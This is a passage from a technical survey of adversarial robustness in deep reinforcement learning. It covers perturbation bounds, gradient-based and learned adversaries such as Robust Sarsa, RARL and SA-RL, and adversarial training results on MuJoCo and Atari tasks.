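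A better proof could not shrink the constant much, because in some tasks the loss is almost as large as the bound allows. For example, an agent at the edge of a cliff might earn 1 for every step it stays put, but −1 for the step on which it first moves forward and for every step afterwards. If it never steps forward when it sees the true state, but does so 1% of the time on a perturbed observation, its value falls from 100 to about −0.5. It therefore loses half the maximum at a distance of only 0.01. If the perturbation instead makes it step forward once in 100,000 steps, it loses 0.1998. This is more than the 0.198 allowed by the original bound, so the original constant was wrong, not just its derivation. The corrected bound allows 0.2.

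Andam and colleagues also replace the largest distance over all states with the average over the states that the policy visits when nobody attacks it. Suppose an adversary can completely change the policy's behaviour, but only in 1% of visited states. The largest distance is 1 and the average is 0.01, so the bound falls from 20,000 to 200, which is much tighter but still too large to guarantee anything.

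The theorem has mainly been used to justify keeping a policy's outputs stable, which the SA-Reg penalty does. It provides almost no evidence that a policy trained this way is safe. A policy with stable outputs may well be robust in a task where mistakes do little harm, but testing this requires attacking the policy.

### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

The three-state example depends on an adversary powerful enough to make one state look like another in which the best action is different. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that real perturbations rarely do this. For example, an invisible change to a few pixels of a Pong screen doesn't move the ball, so the paddle should still move the same way.

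They turn this observation into an assumption. The "intrinsic" neighbourhood of a state contains only those observations in B(s) for which the best action is the same as in s:

B*(s) = { ŝ in B(s) : argmax Q*(ŝ, a) = argmax Q*(s, a) }

Here argmax returns the action or actions with the highest value. If the adversary must stay within B*(s), an optimal robust policy exists. It is deterministic and stationary, and it is the best policy of the ordinary MDP. In principle, then, an agent can become robust without giving up any nominal return.

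The published proof uses a new Bellman-type operator, but the core of the argument is short. The ordinary optimal policy takes a best action on every observation that the adversary may show, so attacks don't reduce its reward. No policy can earn more than this, with or without an attack. In the three-state world, the adversary could still confuse S2 with S3, since the agent should stay in both, but could no longer make either look like S1, so the normal optimum would still earn 100. The result follows almost directly from the assumption, so it can be relied on only where the assumption holds.

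Li and colleagues defend it by showing that exceptions can occur only within ε of a state where either two or more actions tie for best, or Q* jumps and the best action changes. They expect both kinds of state to be rare in complex tasks and estimate the volume of the exceptional region at about ε^d for a state with d dimensions, which would be tiny.

That estimate looks too optimistic. It is right if ties occur only at isolated points. But if Q* is continuous and the best action is "left" in one part of a connected state space and "right" in another, the ties have to separate the two parts, so they form a curve in two dimensions and a surface in three. The volume within ε of such a boundary shrinks in proportion to ε, however many dimensions there are. Volume is also the wrong measure if the agent spends much of its time near the boundary, as a car does when it steers around an obstacle.

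A better argument for their conclusion in smooth tasks is that mistakes near a tie lose little value. If each Q*-value changes by at most L per unit of perturbation, an ideal agent that acts on an observation at distance ε from the true state loses at most 2Lε at that step, and at most 2Lε/(1−γ) in total. The loss can be large where Q* jumps, for example where a small error in position determines whether the agent stays on the road or hits the wall.

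The assumption is therefore more plausible for some tasks than for others. It seems very plausible for Atari games with budgets of about one grey level, and Li and colleagues support it with FGSM and PGD attacks. For a robot whose inputs are positions and velocities, a perturbed observation describes a different physical state, which may call for a different action. Their theory also covers only a finite set of actions. When actions are continuous, the best torque usually shifts a little with every change of state, so almost no perturbation leaves it exactly the same. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, although the smoothness argument still can.

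Li and colleagues argue that agents trained to find the ordinary optimum fail badly, even if that optimum is robust, because training makes the average error small, and a small average still allows rare large errors. They construct a task in which a learned Q-function can be arbitrarily close to Q* on average and pick a wrong action in only a tiny fraction of states, yet almost every state has a harmful perturbation nearby. If the largest error is small instead, the vulnerable region shrinks to a band about 2ε wide. They therefore argue for a training loss that targets the largest error.

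Training may not find a robust optimum even when one exists. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, December 2025) compared ordinary policy optimisation with training against the strongest adversary on four MuJoCo tasks. Training against the adversary lowered the nominal return by 32% to 72%. On HalfCheetah, the nominal return fell from 5,048 to 1,412, while the return under the worst of six attacks rose from −213 to 1,079.

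They attribute the loss to optimisation, because a strong adversary creates many points where the gradient vanishes and a mediocre but robust policy stops improving. They found the same effect in a two-state, two-action task that satisfies the intrinsic assumption, so poor optimisation alone can cause the loss. In the MuJoCo tasks, where actions are continuous and the assumption is doubtful, some of the return may also be lost because robustness itself requires giving it up.

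### Fragile networks and fragile policies

The cause of a failure under attack affects which defence can help. Zhang and colleagues made this point in 2021 with a gridworld, a small map on which the agent moves from cell to cell. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, which ends the episode, and −1 for hitting a trap. Its policy is a table with one entry per cell, so there is no neural network for the adversary to exploit. The adversary may report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one.

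Without an attack, the agent reaches the target and earns a reward of 1. Under the worst adversary, it repeatedly runs into a trap, and its undiscounted total reward falls without limit. The agent still takes the best action for the cell it observes, but its route passes so close to the traps that an error of one cell can send it into one.

Zhang and colleagues call this an intrinsic weakness of the policy, and distinguish it from the fragility of the network that approximates the policy. A Pong agent has a fragile network if invisible noise makes it misread the ball's position, whereas the car has a fragile policy because it follows a sound route from a slightly wrong GPS position. The intrinsic assumption makes almost the same distinction. Where it holds, the ideal policy is robust, so any failure must come from the approximation. The assumption fails near the traps of the gridworld, because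 neighbouring cells require different moves.

Robust learning that smooths the policy's outputs is meant for fragile networks and helps little in the gridworld. If a policy must act the same way in every pair of neighbouring cells, it must act the same way everywhere, so it can't steer around traps. Adversarial training is better suited to fragile policies, because an agent that keeps getting pushed into traps has an incentive to learn a wider route around them.

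Memory can also help, because a reported state that doesn't fit the agent's previous reports and moves can reveal the adversary. In the gridworld, Zhang and colleagues fixed the adversary, which makes the agent's problem a POMDP, and used a standard POMDP solver to find a controller with eight internal states that earned a near-perfect reward. However, an adversary that adapted to the controller might do better than the fixed one. POMDP solvers also don't scale to tasks of the size used in deep reinforcement learning, so the same paper uses recurrent networks (networks with memory) for ATLA.

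Their experiments with simulated robots give some support to this division of labour. On Ant, which has 111 inputs, an agent trained with the SA-Reg penalty kept a return of 2,511 under the strongest attack, while an ATLA agent with memory kept only 716. On Hopper, which has 11 inputs, the ATLA agent did better, with 1,224 against 1,076, but the difference is small compared with the variation between episodes. Varying the weight of the penalty gives better evidence. No weight brought the penalised Hopper agent up to the level of ATLA, and the largest cut its return without an attack to 1,436, so smoothing alone did not make the agent robust. Combining the two methods gave the best result on both robots, 3,765 on Ant and 1,772 on Hopper, as one would expect if each repairs a different weakness.

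The families do not match the weaknesses exactly. WocaR-RL and VALT are robust learning methods, but they estimate returns under attack over many steps, so they can penalise a route that passes too close to a trap. Adversarial training may also make a network smoother if the adversary exploits its rough spots often enough. On image-based games, where the network is probably the main problem, Zhang and colleagues judged that early attempts at adversarial training had not been very successful and that controlling the smoothness of the Q-function worked better.

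## Adversarial training with perturbations computed from gradients

The most direct way to prepare an agent for perturbed observations is to attack it during training. Mądry and colleagues did this successfully with image classifiers, and from 2017 several groups tried it on reinforcement learning agents. Their first results looked promising, but the groups had tested their agents only against weak attacks or none.

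### The training loop

Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The environment is in a true state s. The adversary follows the gradient of the agent's current network to a harmful observation ŝ in B(s).
2. The agent sees ŝ and chooses an action a.
3. The environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state s′, both of which depend on s and a.
4. The agent stores the step and updates its network, which also changes the gradient that the adversary will follow next.

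FGSM adds one gradient computation to each attacked step, and ten-step PGD adds ten. Many versions attack only some of the steps.

In this loop, a DQN agent can store either the perturbed observations or the true states. If it stores what it saw, (ŝ, a, r, ŝ′), it learns from the target r + γ max Q(ŝ′, a′). It can also store (s, a, r, s′) and learn from r + γ max Q(s′, a′), because the designers control the simulated attack and know the true states. PPO is less flexible because it has to compute both probabilities in its ratio for the observation the agent acted on.

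In Q-learning, it matters a lot whether the agent stores the true state or the state it saw. In the three-state world, suppose the agent is in S1, where it should move on, and the adversary shows it S2, so it stays and earns nothing. If the agent stores the true state, it correctly learns that staying in S1 earns nothing, but this does not change what it will do the next time it sees S2, so the same attack will work again. If the agent stores what it saw, the value of staying in S2 falls towards an average over the states that the adversary has disguised as S2, and the agent can learn to hedge. But this average shifts whenever the adversary changes its behaviour, and a gradient-based adversary changes with every update.

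Learning from true states gives a steadier target. Tabular Q-learning then approaches Q*, the values of the best policy without an attack, provided the agent tries every action often enough in every state. The attack affects which states the agent visits but not the values it is trying to learn.

### The first experiments

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, trained an A3C agent on Pong until it played optimally. They then kept training it while perturbing every frame, either with FGSM at a budget of 0.001 or 0.005 or with random noise of up to 0.05 or 0.1. They froze the retrained agent and tested it against FGSM at budgets of up to 0.01. Both kinds of retraining made the agent more resilient, and FGSM seemed to help more than noise.

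Kos and Song also mapped which action the agent would choose at points around a single frame. The map was a patchwork of different actions before retraining, and retraining seemed to fragment it further. One frame is weak evidence, but it suggests the agent had learned to cope with FGSM without its outputs becoming any more stable. They warned that slower attacks based on optimisation might still succeed.

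In another of their experiments, perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 times an episode, did little damage, while perturbing only when the agent's value function was high, about 120 times an episode, did far more. Training that attacks a random share of the frames therefore probably wastes many attacks on frames where they do little damage.

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, attacked DQN agents on Pong and Breakout. Once training had nearly converged, they began perturbing each observation with a fixed probability, using FGSM with a budget of 0.004. When they attacked 20% or 40% of observations, the agents' scores fell for a while and then recovered. At 80% or 100%, the agents did not recover within the experiment. They suggest that an agent can adapt only after its replay memory contains enough perturbed steps. This would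 explain the initial fall but not the failure at high rates.

The agents that recovered played almost as well as before without an attack, and they withstood FGSM on every frame better than ordinary agents did. The improvement was modest. Zhang and colleagues reported a rise from −21 to −5 on Pong, where a perfect score is +21.

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues presented ARPL, a method for continuous control, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning* (2017) and tested it on four tasks. Its adversary follows the gradient of the squared size of the agent's action. This is at best a rough guide to harm, because a weak action in one state can do more damage than a strong action in another. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues criticised this objective as a heuristic. They also objected that ARPL's results had high variance and that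 Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues had compared the highest return among several agents instead of the average.

The attack by Pattanaik and colleagues tries to make the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value. The FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues only pushes the agent away from its best action, which may reduce its return very little. If three actions are worth 10, 9.8 and 2, the agent loses 0.2 by taking the second instead of the first, but 8 by taking the third. Pattanaik and colleagues compute the gradient that makes the worst action more likely, try several random step lengths in that direction, and keep the perturbation whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value in the true state.

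On CartPole and Mountain Car, this attack did more damage than FGSM, and so did drawing random perturbations and keeping the worst by the same test. These tasks have only four and two inputs respectively, so a random search can cover the small set of possible perturbations quite well.

Pattanaik and colleagues took agents that had already learned the task and trained them under this attack for the same number of steps again. They used double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values, and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a policy network to choose continuous actions and a second network, the critic, to estimate their Q-values. The retrained agents did better than ordinary ones when the simulator's physical parameters changed, such as the mass of the cart or the length of the pole. The ordinary agents had trained for equally long, so extra training does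 not explain the gain. This test of changed dynamics does not show whether the agents could withstand perturbed observations. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) notes that none of these early defences guarantees a better return under attack.

### Why critics can mislead an attack

An attack that uses a critic lowers the value of the agent's action by taking repeated steps

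ŝ ← ŝ − η ∇ Q(s, π(ŝ))

and projecting the result back into B(s). Here η is the step size and the gradient is with respect to ŝ. The action π(ŝ) comes from the false observation, but its value has to be the value in the true state s, where the agent will carry it out. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the original formula used Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)) instead, and found that the corrected attack was more successful.

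This mistake is hard to avoid with PPO, which learns V(s) and has no Q-function. Earlier attacks on PPO therefore looked for the observation with the lowest V(ŝ), the state that would be worst if it were real. Showing the agent such a state can be harmless or even helpful. For example, a driving agent will brake or steer away if it is shown a position where it is about to hit a wall, so an adversary that wants it to crash has to show it a position that looks safe.

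Even with the correct formula, the attack depends on the quality of the critic. A poorly trained critic gives the wrong direction, and a critic whose output changes erratically with tiny changes in its input gives a direction that is useless a short distance away. On Walker2d, the attack on V reduced the return of an ordinary PPO agent only from 4,620 to 4,589, a smaller drop than random noise caused. Training against such a weak attack is unlikely to make an agent robust to a stronger one.

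### Maximal action difference and Robust Sarsa

Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks that do not depend on the agent's own critic. The **maximal action difference (MAD)** attack looks for the observation that changes the policy's output the most:

max KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ), over all ŝ in B(s)

A PPO policy for a robot usually draws its action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a covariance Σ that does not depend on the state. Up to a constant factor, the quantity to maximise is then

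(μ(s) − μ(ŝ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(ŝ))

This is the squared change in the mean action, with more weight on components where the policy is normally precise. Its gradient is zero at ŝ = s because the divergence is at its minimum there, so an attack that starts from the true state never moves. Zhang and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to the gradient steps, to move the search away from that point.

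MAD needs no estimate of future reward, so it cannot tell a harmful change from a harmless one. The **Robust Sarsa (RS)** attack addresses this by training its own critic. Sarsa is an older algorithm that estimates the value of a fixed policy from sequences of state, action, reward, next state and next action. The attacker runs the frozen agent, records these sequences, and trains a network Q_RS to minimise the sum over all recorded steps of

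[ r + γQ_RS(s′, a′) − Q_RS(s, a) ]² + λ max [ Q_RS(s, â) − Q_RS(s, a) ]²

The first term trains the network to satisfy the Bellman equation for the agent's actual policy. In the second, the maximum is over actions â close to a, for example within 0.05 when actions run from 0 to 1. This term penalises a critic whose value changes sharply when the action changes slightly. Without it, the attack could lower Q_RS without reducing the agent's actual reward. Once the critic is trained, the attacker follows the gradient of Q_RS(s, π(ŝ)). Computing that gradient still requires the policy's weights, but the attack no longer depends on which critic the agent trained with, or whether it had one.

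Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks on ordinary PPO agents:

| Task | Nominal return | Attack on V | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Walker2d, MAD did barely more damage than random noise, which left a return of 4,480. On Humanoid, the return was slightly higher under the attack on V than without an attack, though the difference is well within the variation between episodes. Testing with either of these attacks alone would have made the ordinary Walker2d agent look robust.

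### How adversarially trained agents fared

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO agents with half or all of their training steps under the attack on V, and DQN agents with half of their frames under attack, following Behzadan and Munir. They tested the PPO agents with five attacks, including MAD, Robust Sarsa and a combination of the two, and the DQN agents with ten-step PGD at a budget of 1/255. For agents with half of their training under attack, the results were:

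| Task | Ordinary agent, nominal | Ordinary agent, attacked | Adversarially trained, nominal | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (PPO) | 3,168 | 733 | 174 | 42 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 4,620 | 914 | −11 | −12 |
| Humanoid (PPO) | 5,271 | 884 | 234 | 98 |
| Pong (DQN) | 21 | −21 | 10 | −21 |
| Freeway (DQN) | 34 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| BankHeist (DQN) | 1,308 | 56 | 1,126 | 9 |

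Adversarial training did not raise the return under attack on any of these tasks. The PPO agents barely learned to move, and attacking them at every training step lowered their nominal returns further. The DQN agents learned to play, though less well than ordinary DQN agents, but PGD attacks defeated them completely.

The Pong result is consistent with the suspicion that such agents become robust only to the attack they trained on. Behzadan and Munir tested with FGSM at 0.004, which is almost the same as the budget of 1/255. The scores of −5 and −21 probably differ mainly because PGD takes ten steps instead of one, although the two groups also used different implementations.

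The PPO failures are harder to explain, since the attack on V hardly affects a fully trained Walker2d agent. One possibility is that a trained agent can keep walking despite errors that prevent an untrained one from learning to walk at all. Kos and Song, and Pattanaik and colleagues, started from agents that had already mastered their task, whereas an agent attacked at every training step never gets to learn undisturbed. If that is the cause, the collapse is stronger evidence against this training schedule than against adversarial training in general.

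The results were milder for DDPG agents. Zhang and colleagues trained 11 agents per setting on each of five tasks and reported the median agent. Attacking half of the training steps slightly raised the return under attack on Reacher (from −27.9 to −25.8) and Walker2d (from 790 to 837), but lowered it on Ant, InvertedPendulum and Hopper, where it fell from 606 to 41. The published nominal returns and standard deviations of these agents are identical to those of the ordinary agents on all five tasks. This looks like a copying error, so only the returns under attack are informative.

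### Raising and adapting the attack strength

Strong attacks can stop an untrained agent from learning, so some methods start with weak ones. Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, raise the attack budget in phases. They run each phase several times and start the next from the best resulting agent. If an agent already withstands a larger budget, they skip to a later phase. On Pong, this produced agents that withstood budgets of up to 25/255, compared with 5/255 for the best earlier method. A2P-SAC, a related method from 2024 that perturbs actions, strengthens the attack when the agent is doing well and weakens it when training becomes unstable.

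These schedules set one strength at a time for the whole environment. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from January 2026, uses the example of a narrow bridge to show why this can fail. In open country an agent can lose nearly all information about its position and still recover, but on the bridge a much smaller error is fatal. If the agent has to cross the bridge, a strength that suits open country makes the task impossible, and the agent gets no reward to learn from.

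The paper's solution is to limit how much of the achievable return an attack may destroy. Let Q_nom be the best achievable value of a state and action without an attack, and Q_worst the best achievable value under the worst allowed attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that knew how to respond to it could still achieve at least

Q_worst + α(Q_nom − Q_worst)

For example, if Q_nom is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a value of at least 68 under the attack. No loss is allowed when α is 1, and the full attack is allowed when α is 0.

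The choice of α also affects which route the agent should prefer. If we ignore a correction term that shrinks with the attack budget, the agent should switch to a safer route when the gain in worst-case value exceeds α/(1−α) times the loss in nominal value. At α = 0.6 this factor is 1.5. Suppose the bridge is worth 100 without an attack and 40 in the worst case, and a detour is worth 90 and 60. The agent should take the detour, because it gains 20 in the worst case, which is more than 1.5 times the 10 it loses without an attack. But if the allowed attacks are so strong that the worst case is equally bad everywhere, the detour gains nothing, and the paper proves that the best policy is then the same as without an attack. Training no longer teaches the agent to avoid dangerous places in that case, though it can still teach it to recover from false observations.

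A deep reinforcement learning agent has no access to these values, so the practical algorithm has to estimate them. It takes an attack's direction from an ordinary gradient attack and handles the magnitude η separately. A slowly updated copy of the agent stands in for the ideal agent, which can respond correctly to the attack. Two additional networks estimate this copy's return. The first estimates the return if the magnitude stays constant, which gives the two ends of the range. The second estimates it if the attack uses η now and remains reward-preserving afterwards.

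At each step, the algorithm tries 40 magnitudes and finds the largest one, η*, that keeps the estimated return above the threshold. It then draws the attack's magnitude from an exponential distribution that puts 99% of its probability below η*. The average draw is about 22% of η*, so most attacks are much milder than the rule permits, but a few are severe. The agent acts on the perturbed observation. The algorithm stores the true states, the action, the reward, and the attack's magnitude and direction in memory, so it can reconstruct what the agent saw. It then updates the agent, the two networks and the slow copy.

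The experiments used HalfCheetah and soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that, like DDPG, trains a policy together with a critic. Agents trained normally for 20 million steps and then under attack for 30 million. Those attacked at a constant magnitude did well at that magnitude but much worse at others, so agents can specialise even when the type of attack stays the same. Drawing the magnitude uniformly at random protected agents against a wider range of magnitudes. Reward-preserving training with α = 0.6 did better than random magnitudes at every attack strength tested and had a higher nominal return, although at a few strengths it did slightly worse than agents trained specifically at those strengths.

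This is good evidence that the strength of training attacks matters, but it comes from one task and three training runs per setting. The test attacks were two one-step gradient attacks and perturbations in random directions, without a learned adversary or Robust Sarsa, which had exposed weaknesses in the earlier agents. The limit on lost return also depends on estimates that may be wrong, since the agent's slow copy may fail at a task that a better agent could still solve.

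### Acting under attack, learning from true states

An agent could avoid unstable targets by acting on attacked observations but learning from true states. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng tested this in November 2026 in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*. Their method, PB-GT, modifies the belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning that Sun and Zheng published in 2024.

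The original method keeps a set M of all the true states that fit the agent's observations and actions so far. After each observation it discards the states that could not have produced it, and after each action it works out where the remaining states could lead. The agent then takes the action with the best worst case:

argmax over a, of min Q(m, a), over all m in both M and B(ŝ)

It uses the same worst-case reasoning in its Bellman target. PB-GT chooses its training actions by this rule while under attack, but updates Q(s, a) with the ordinary target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), computed from the true states. Once trained, it drops the set M and takes the action with the highest value for its observation, so it is as fast as an ordinary agent.

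Venkatesh and colleagues wanted to know whether the robustness of the original method comes from the learned values or from the rule for acting. They therefore tried both sets of values with both rules. Their first task was a 5 × 5 grid with a reward of 10 at the goal, −10 at a bomb and −1 for every other step, where the adversary may report a neighbouring cell. They trained 21 attackers and recorded the worst return for each of 500 agents, counting the absence of an attack as a 22nd condition:

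| Learned values | Rule for acting | Mean nominal return | Mean worst return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | Highest value | 7 | −969 |
| PB-GT | Highest value | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Best worst case | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Highest value | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Best worst case | −687 | −744 |

PB-GT as designed did hardly better than ordinary Q-learning. Most of the improvement came from the worst-case rule, regardless of which values the agent had learned. Even this improvement is of little practical use on the grid, because the rule made the pessimistic agent so cautious that about 70% of its unattacked episodes reached the 1,000-step limit.

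The worst-case rule worked much better on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole for up to 500 steps. Venkatesh and colleagues applied it to an ordinary agent's network without further training, and the agent scored 500 against an attacker that searched at random for harmful perturbations with a budget of 0.05. Under the same attack, the ordinary agent averaged 300 without the rule, and PB-GT averaged 134. PB-GT's return without an attack also fell, from 500 to 418. However, the trained pessimistic agent took about 34 times as long as an ordinary one to make each decision, and the rule requires knowledge of the attack budget and, in this version, of the environment's dynamics. Its advantage also shrank at larger budgets. The CartPole results come from five training runs in which PB-GT adjusted only the last layer of the network, so they do not show how well full retraining would have worked.

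The theory of Q-learning nevertheless predicts the failure of PB-GT. The Q-learning target moves the network's estimates towards the values of the best policy without an attack, and the network never receives a perturbed observation during an update. In the reward-preserving experiments, SAC's critic also learns from true states, but its policy network receives the perturbed observations. The policy network can therefore learn which action to take on a perturbed observation, while the critic evaluates that action in the true state.

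## Adversarial training against a learned adversary

A gradient-based adversary chooses each perturbation separately, so it can miss a small error that causes the agent to fail ten steps later. A learned adversary can find such errors because reinforcement learning trains it to lower the agent's return over the whole episode. The best-known early version comes from robotics, where the adversary pushed the robot but did not change its observations.

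### RARL: an adversary that applies forces

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) aimed to make policies trained in a simulator keep working when the real robot or floor differed from the simulated one. They reasoned that a simulator's errors act like extra forces. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is much like a force dragging on the robot's feet. Their method, RARL, therefore trains a second agent to apply the most damaging forces it can find.

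At each step, the agent and the adversary both see the true state s. The agent chooses an action a, the adversary chooses a force f, and the environment returns a reward r. The agent receives r and the adversary receives −r, which makes the game zero-sum. The objective is

max over π, min over ν, of E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, fₜ) ]

where π is the agent's policy and ν is the adversary's. Solving this game exactly is impractical when actions are continuous, so RARL alternates. It holds the adversary fixed while it improves the agent with TRPO, then holds the agent fixed while it improves the adversary, and repeats.

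The designers decide where the adversary can push and set its maximum force. On Hopper it pushes the foot, and on HalfCheetah (a two-legged running robot) it pushes the torso and both feet. If the maximum force is zero, RARL is ordinary training, and if it is too large, the agent cannot do the task at all. The adversaries learned sensible tactics. For example, when a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have been easier to handle because the cart could have slowed down.

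Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone. Without an adversary at test time, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, against 5,093 for the best TRPO policy, and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d. The best policies were about equal on Hopper and Swimmer, but the average over all 50 was higher for RARL. RARL policies also did better when the robot's mass or the floor's friction changed, and when a new adversary was trained against the finished policy.

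RARL raised the nominal return, whereas training on perturbed observations usually lowers it. A likely reason is that a push makes the task harder but the agent still sees the true state, so it can notice the push and correct for it. RARL therefore gives the agent no practice with false observations, and none of these tests included any.

### Overfitting to one opponent

An agent that always trains against the same adversary may learn to beat only that adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind in a given place always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there and may fall over when the wind stops. Adding random noise to the adversary's choices doesn't help much. With a little noise, the robot can still lean against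 the average wind, and with a lot of noise, the gusts cancel out. In both cases, the robot never learns that a strong, steady wind could come from either side.

Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP) trains several adversaries and picks one at random for each episode. If the agent starts to specialise against one, another can exploit the resulting weakness. The adversaries differ only because they start from different random weights and learn from different episodes. Each perturbs the agent's actions by adding at most 0.25 to commands that range from −1 to 1.

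To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues ran agents against adversaries from other training runs. Agents that had trained with a single adversary did well against their own but very badly against the others. Agents that had trained with three adversaries did about equally well against all of them. This could simply mean that the adversaries in a population are weaker, so the more convincing evidence comes from simulators with altered friction, which no adversary had controlled. The average returns over ten training runs were:

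| Task | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The population of adversaries helped a great deal on Hopper, somewhat on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. On Hopper, returns rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined, perhaps because total training stayed the same and each adversary got a smaller share.

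One adversary was enough to double Hopper's return in this test, but it lowered the return from 1,182 to 1,094 in another test with different masses and friction. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL gave more consistent gains because its designers chose by hand which joints the adversary could push.

### Adversaries that are too strong

A zero-sum adversary has no incentive to let the agent succeed. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that it almost always does best by applying disturbances at full strength, and gives it an extra reward for using weaker ones. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the agent, which makes its disturbances too aggressive and training unstable. That paper divides the agent's accumulated cost by the accumulated squared size of the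 disturbances, so a stronger disturbance benefits the adversary only if it does enough additional damage.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) changes both the adversary's reward and the way the agent learns. RARL looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In practice, engineers fix the agent's policy before the disturbances occur. This order matches a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower then chooses its best response. In simple zero-sum games the two equilibria are often the same, but with neural network policies the order of moves can matter. Huang and colleagues show that, if the follower always has exactly one best response, the leader earns at least as much in a Stackelberg equilibrium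 as in any Nash equilibrium.

Their adversary maximises

α × (−R_agent) + (1 − α) × R_best

where R_agent is the agent's return and R_best is the highest return that any agent could earn under the same disturbances. A third network, the oracle, estimates R_best by training in the environment that the adversary has created. Suppose the adversary can either make a task impossible, so that every agent earns 0, or make it merely hard, so that the agent earns 20 but a perfect agent would earn 90. A zero-sum adversary (α = 1) makes it impossible. With α = 0.5, the impossible task is worth 0 to the adversary and the hard one is worth 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 90 = 35, so it chooses the hard one. As the agent improves, that task becomes less attractive and the adversary has to look for another.

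The agent also takes into account how the adversary will respond. If θ and ψ are the weights of the agent and the adversary, and ψ* is the adversary's best response, the agent follows the gradient

dR/dθ = ∂R/∂θ + (dψ*/dθ) ∂R/∂ψ

An ordinary policy gradient has only the first term, which treats the adversary as fixed. The second term requires second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of weights, so even a small network with 5,000 weights needs a matrix of 25 million entries.

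In one experiment, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a highway while the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 iterations, the zero-sum adversary had learned to block the lane completely, and the agent learned only to drive off the end of the ramp. With α = 0.5, the agent learned to enter the middle lane and move straight on to the far one, which worked over a wide range of aggressiveness. In a second task, landing a spacecraft with delayed controls, agents did well with α at 0.4 or 0.5 but became overcautious at 0.6 and above. The right α may therefore be hard to guess, but a version that tuned it automatically did about as well as the best fixed values.

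When Huang and colleagues kept the adversary's reward the same and changed only the gradient, the full gradient made training noticeably more stable. These results come from two small tasks with five training runs per method, and neither task involved false observations.

### SA-RL: an adversary that perturbs observations

In the 2021 paper that introduced ATLA, Zhang and colleagues moved the learned adversary from forces to observations. Because the adversary's problem against a fixed policy is itself an MDP, any standard algorithm can train it. The resulting attack, which later authors named SA-RL, works as follows:

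1. The adversary sees the true state s.
2. Its network outputs a perturbation Δ, with one number for each input.
3. The attack adds Δ to s and projects the sum into the perturbation set B(s). For a box, this means clipping each number. If a joint angle is 0.50, the budget is 0.075 and the adversary outputs +0.2, the agent sees 0.575.
4. The agent acts on the perturbed observation ŝ. The environment returns a reward r and the next true state s′.
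5. The adversary stores (s, Δ, −r, s′) and PPO updates its network.

Because of the projection, the adversary can't break the budget, so it does not have to learn to respect it.

Against ordinary PPO agents, SA-RL did more damage than any of five other attacks on all four tasks tested. The difference was largest on Ant and HalfCheetah:

| Task | Nominal return | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
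| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 |

Robust Sarsa made the Ant and HalfCheetah agents stop. SA-RL made them run backwards, which costs them reward at every step.

A trained network only approximates the worst adversary, and training it well takes a lot of work. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings for each agent and kept the most damaging one. Robust Sarsa still did more damage than SA-RL in 5 of the 28 combinations of task and training method they tested, and four of those five agents had trained against a learned adversary. A single run of SA-RL is therefore weak evidence that an agent is robust.

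### ATLA: training the agent and the adversary in turn

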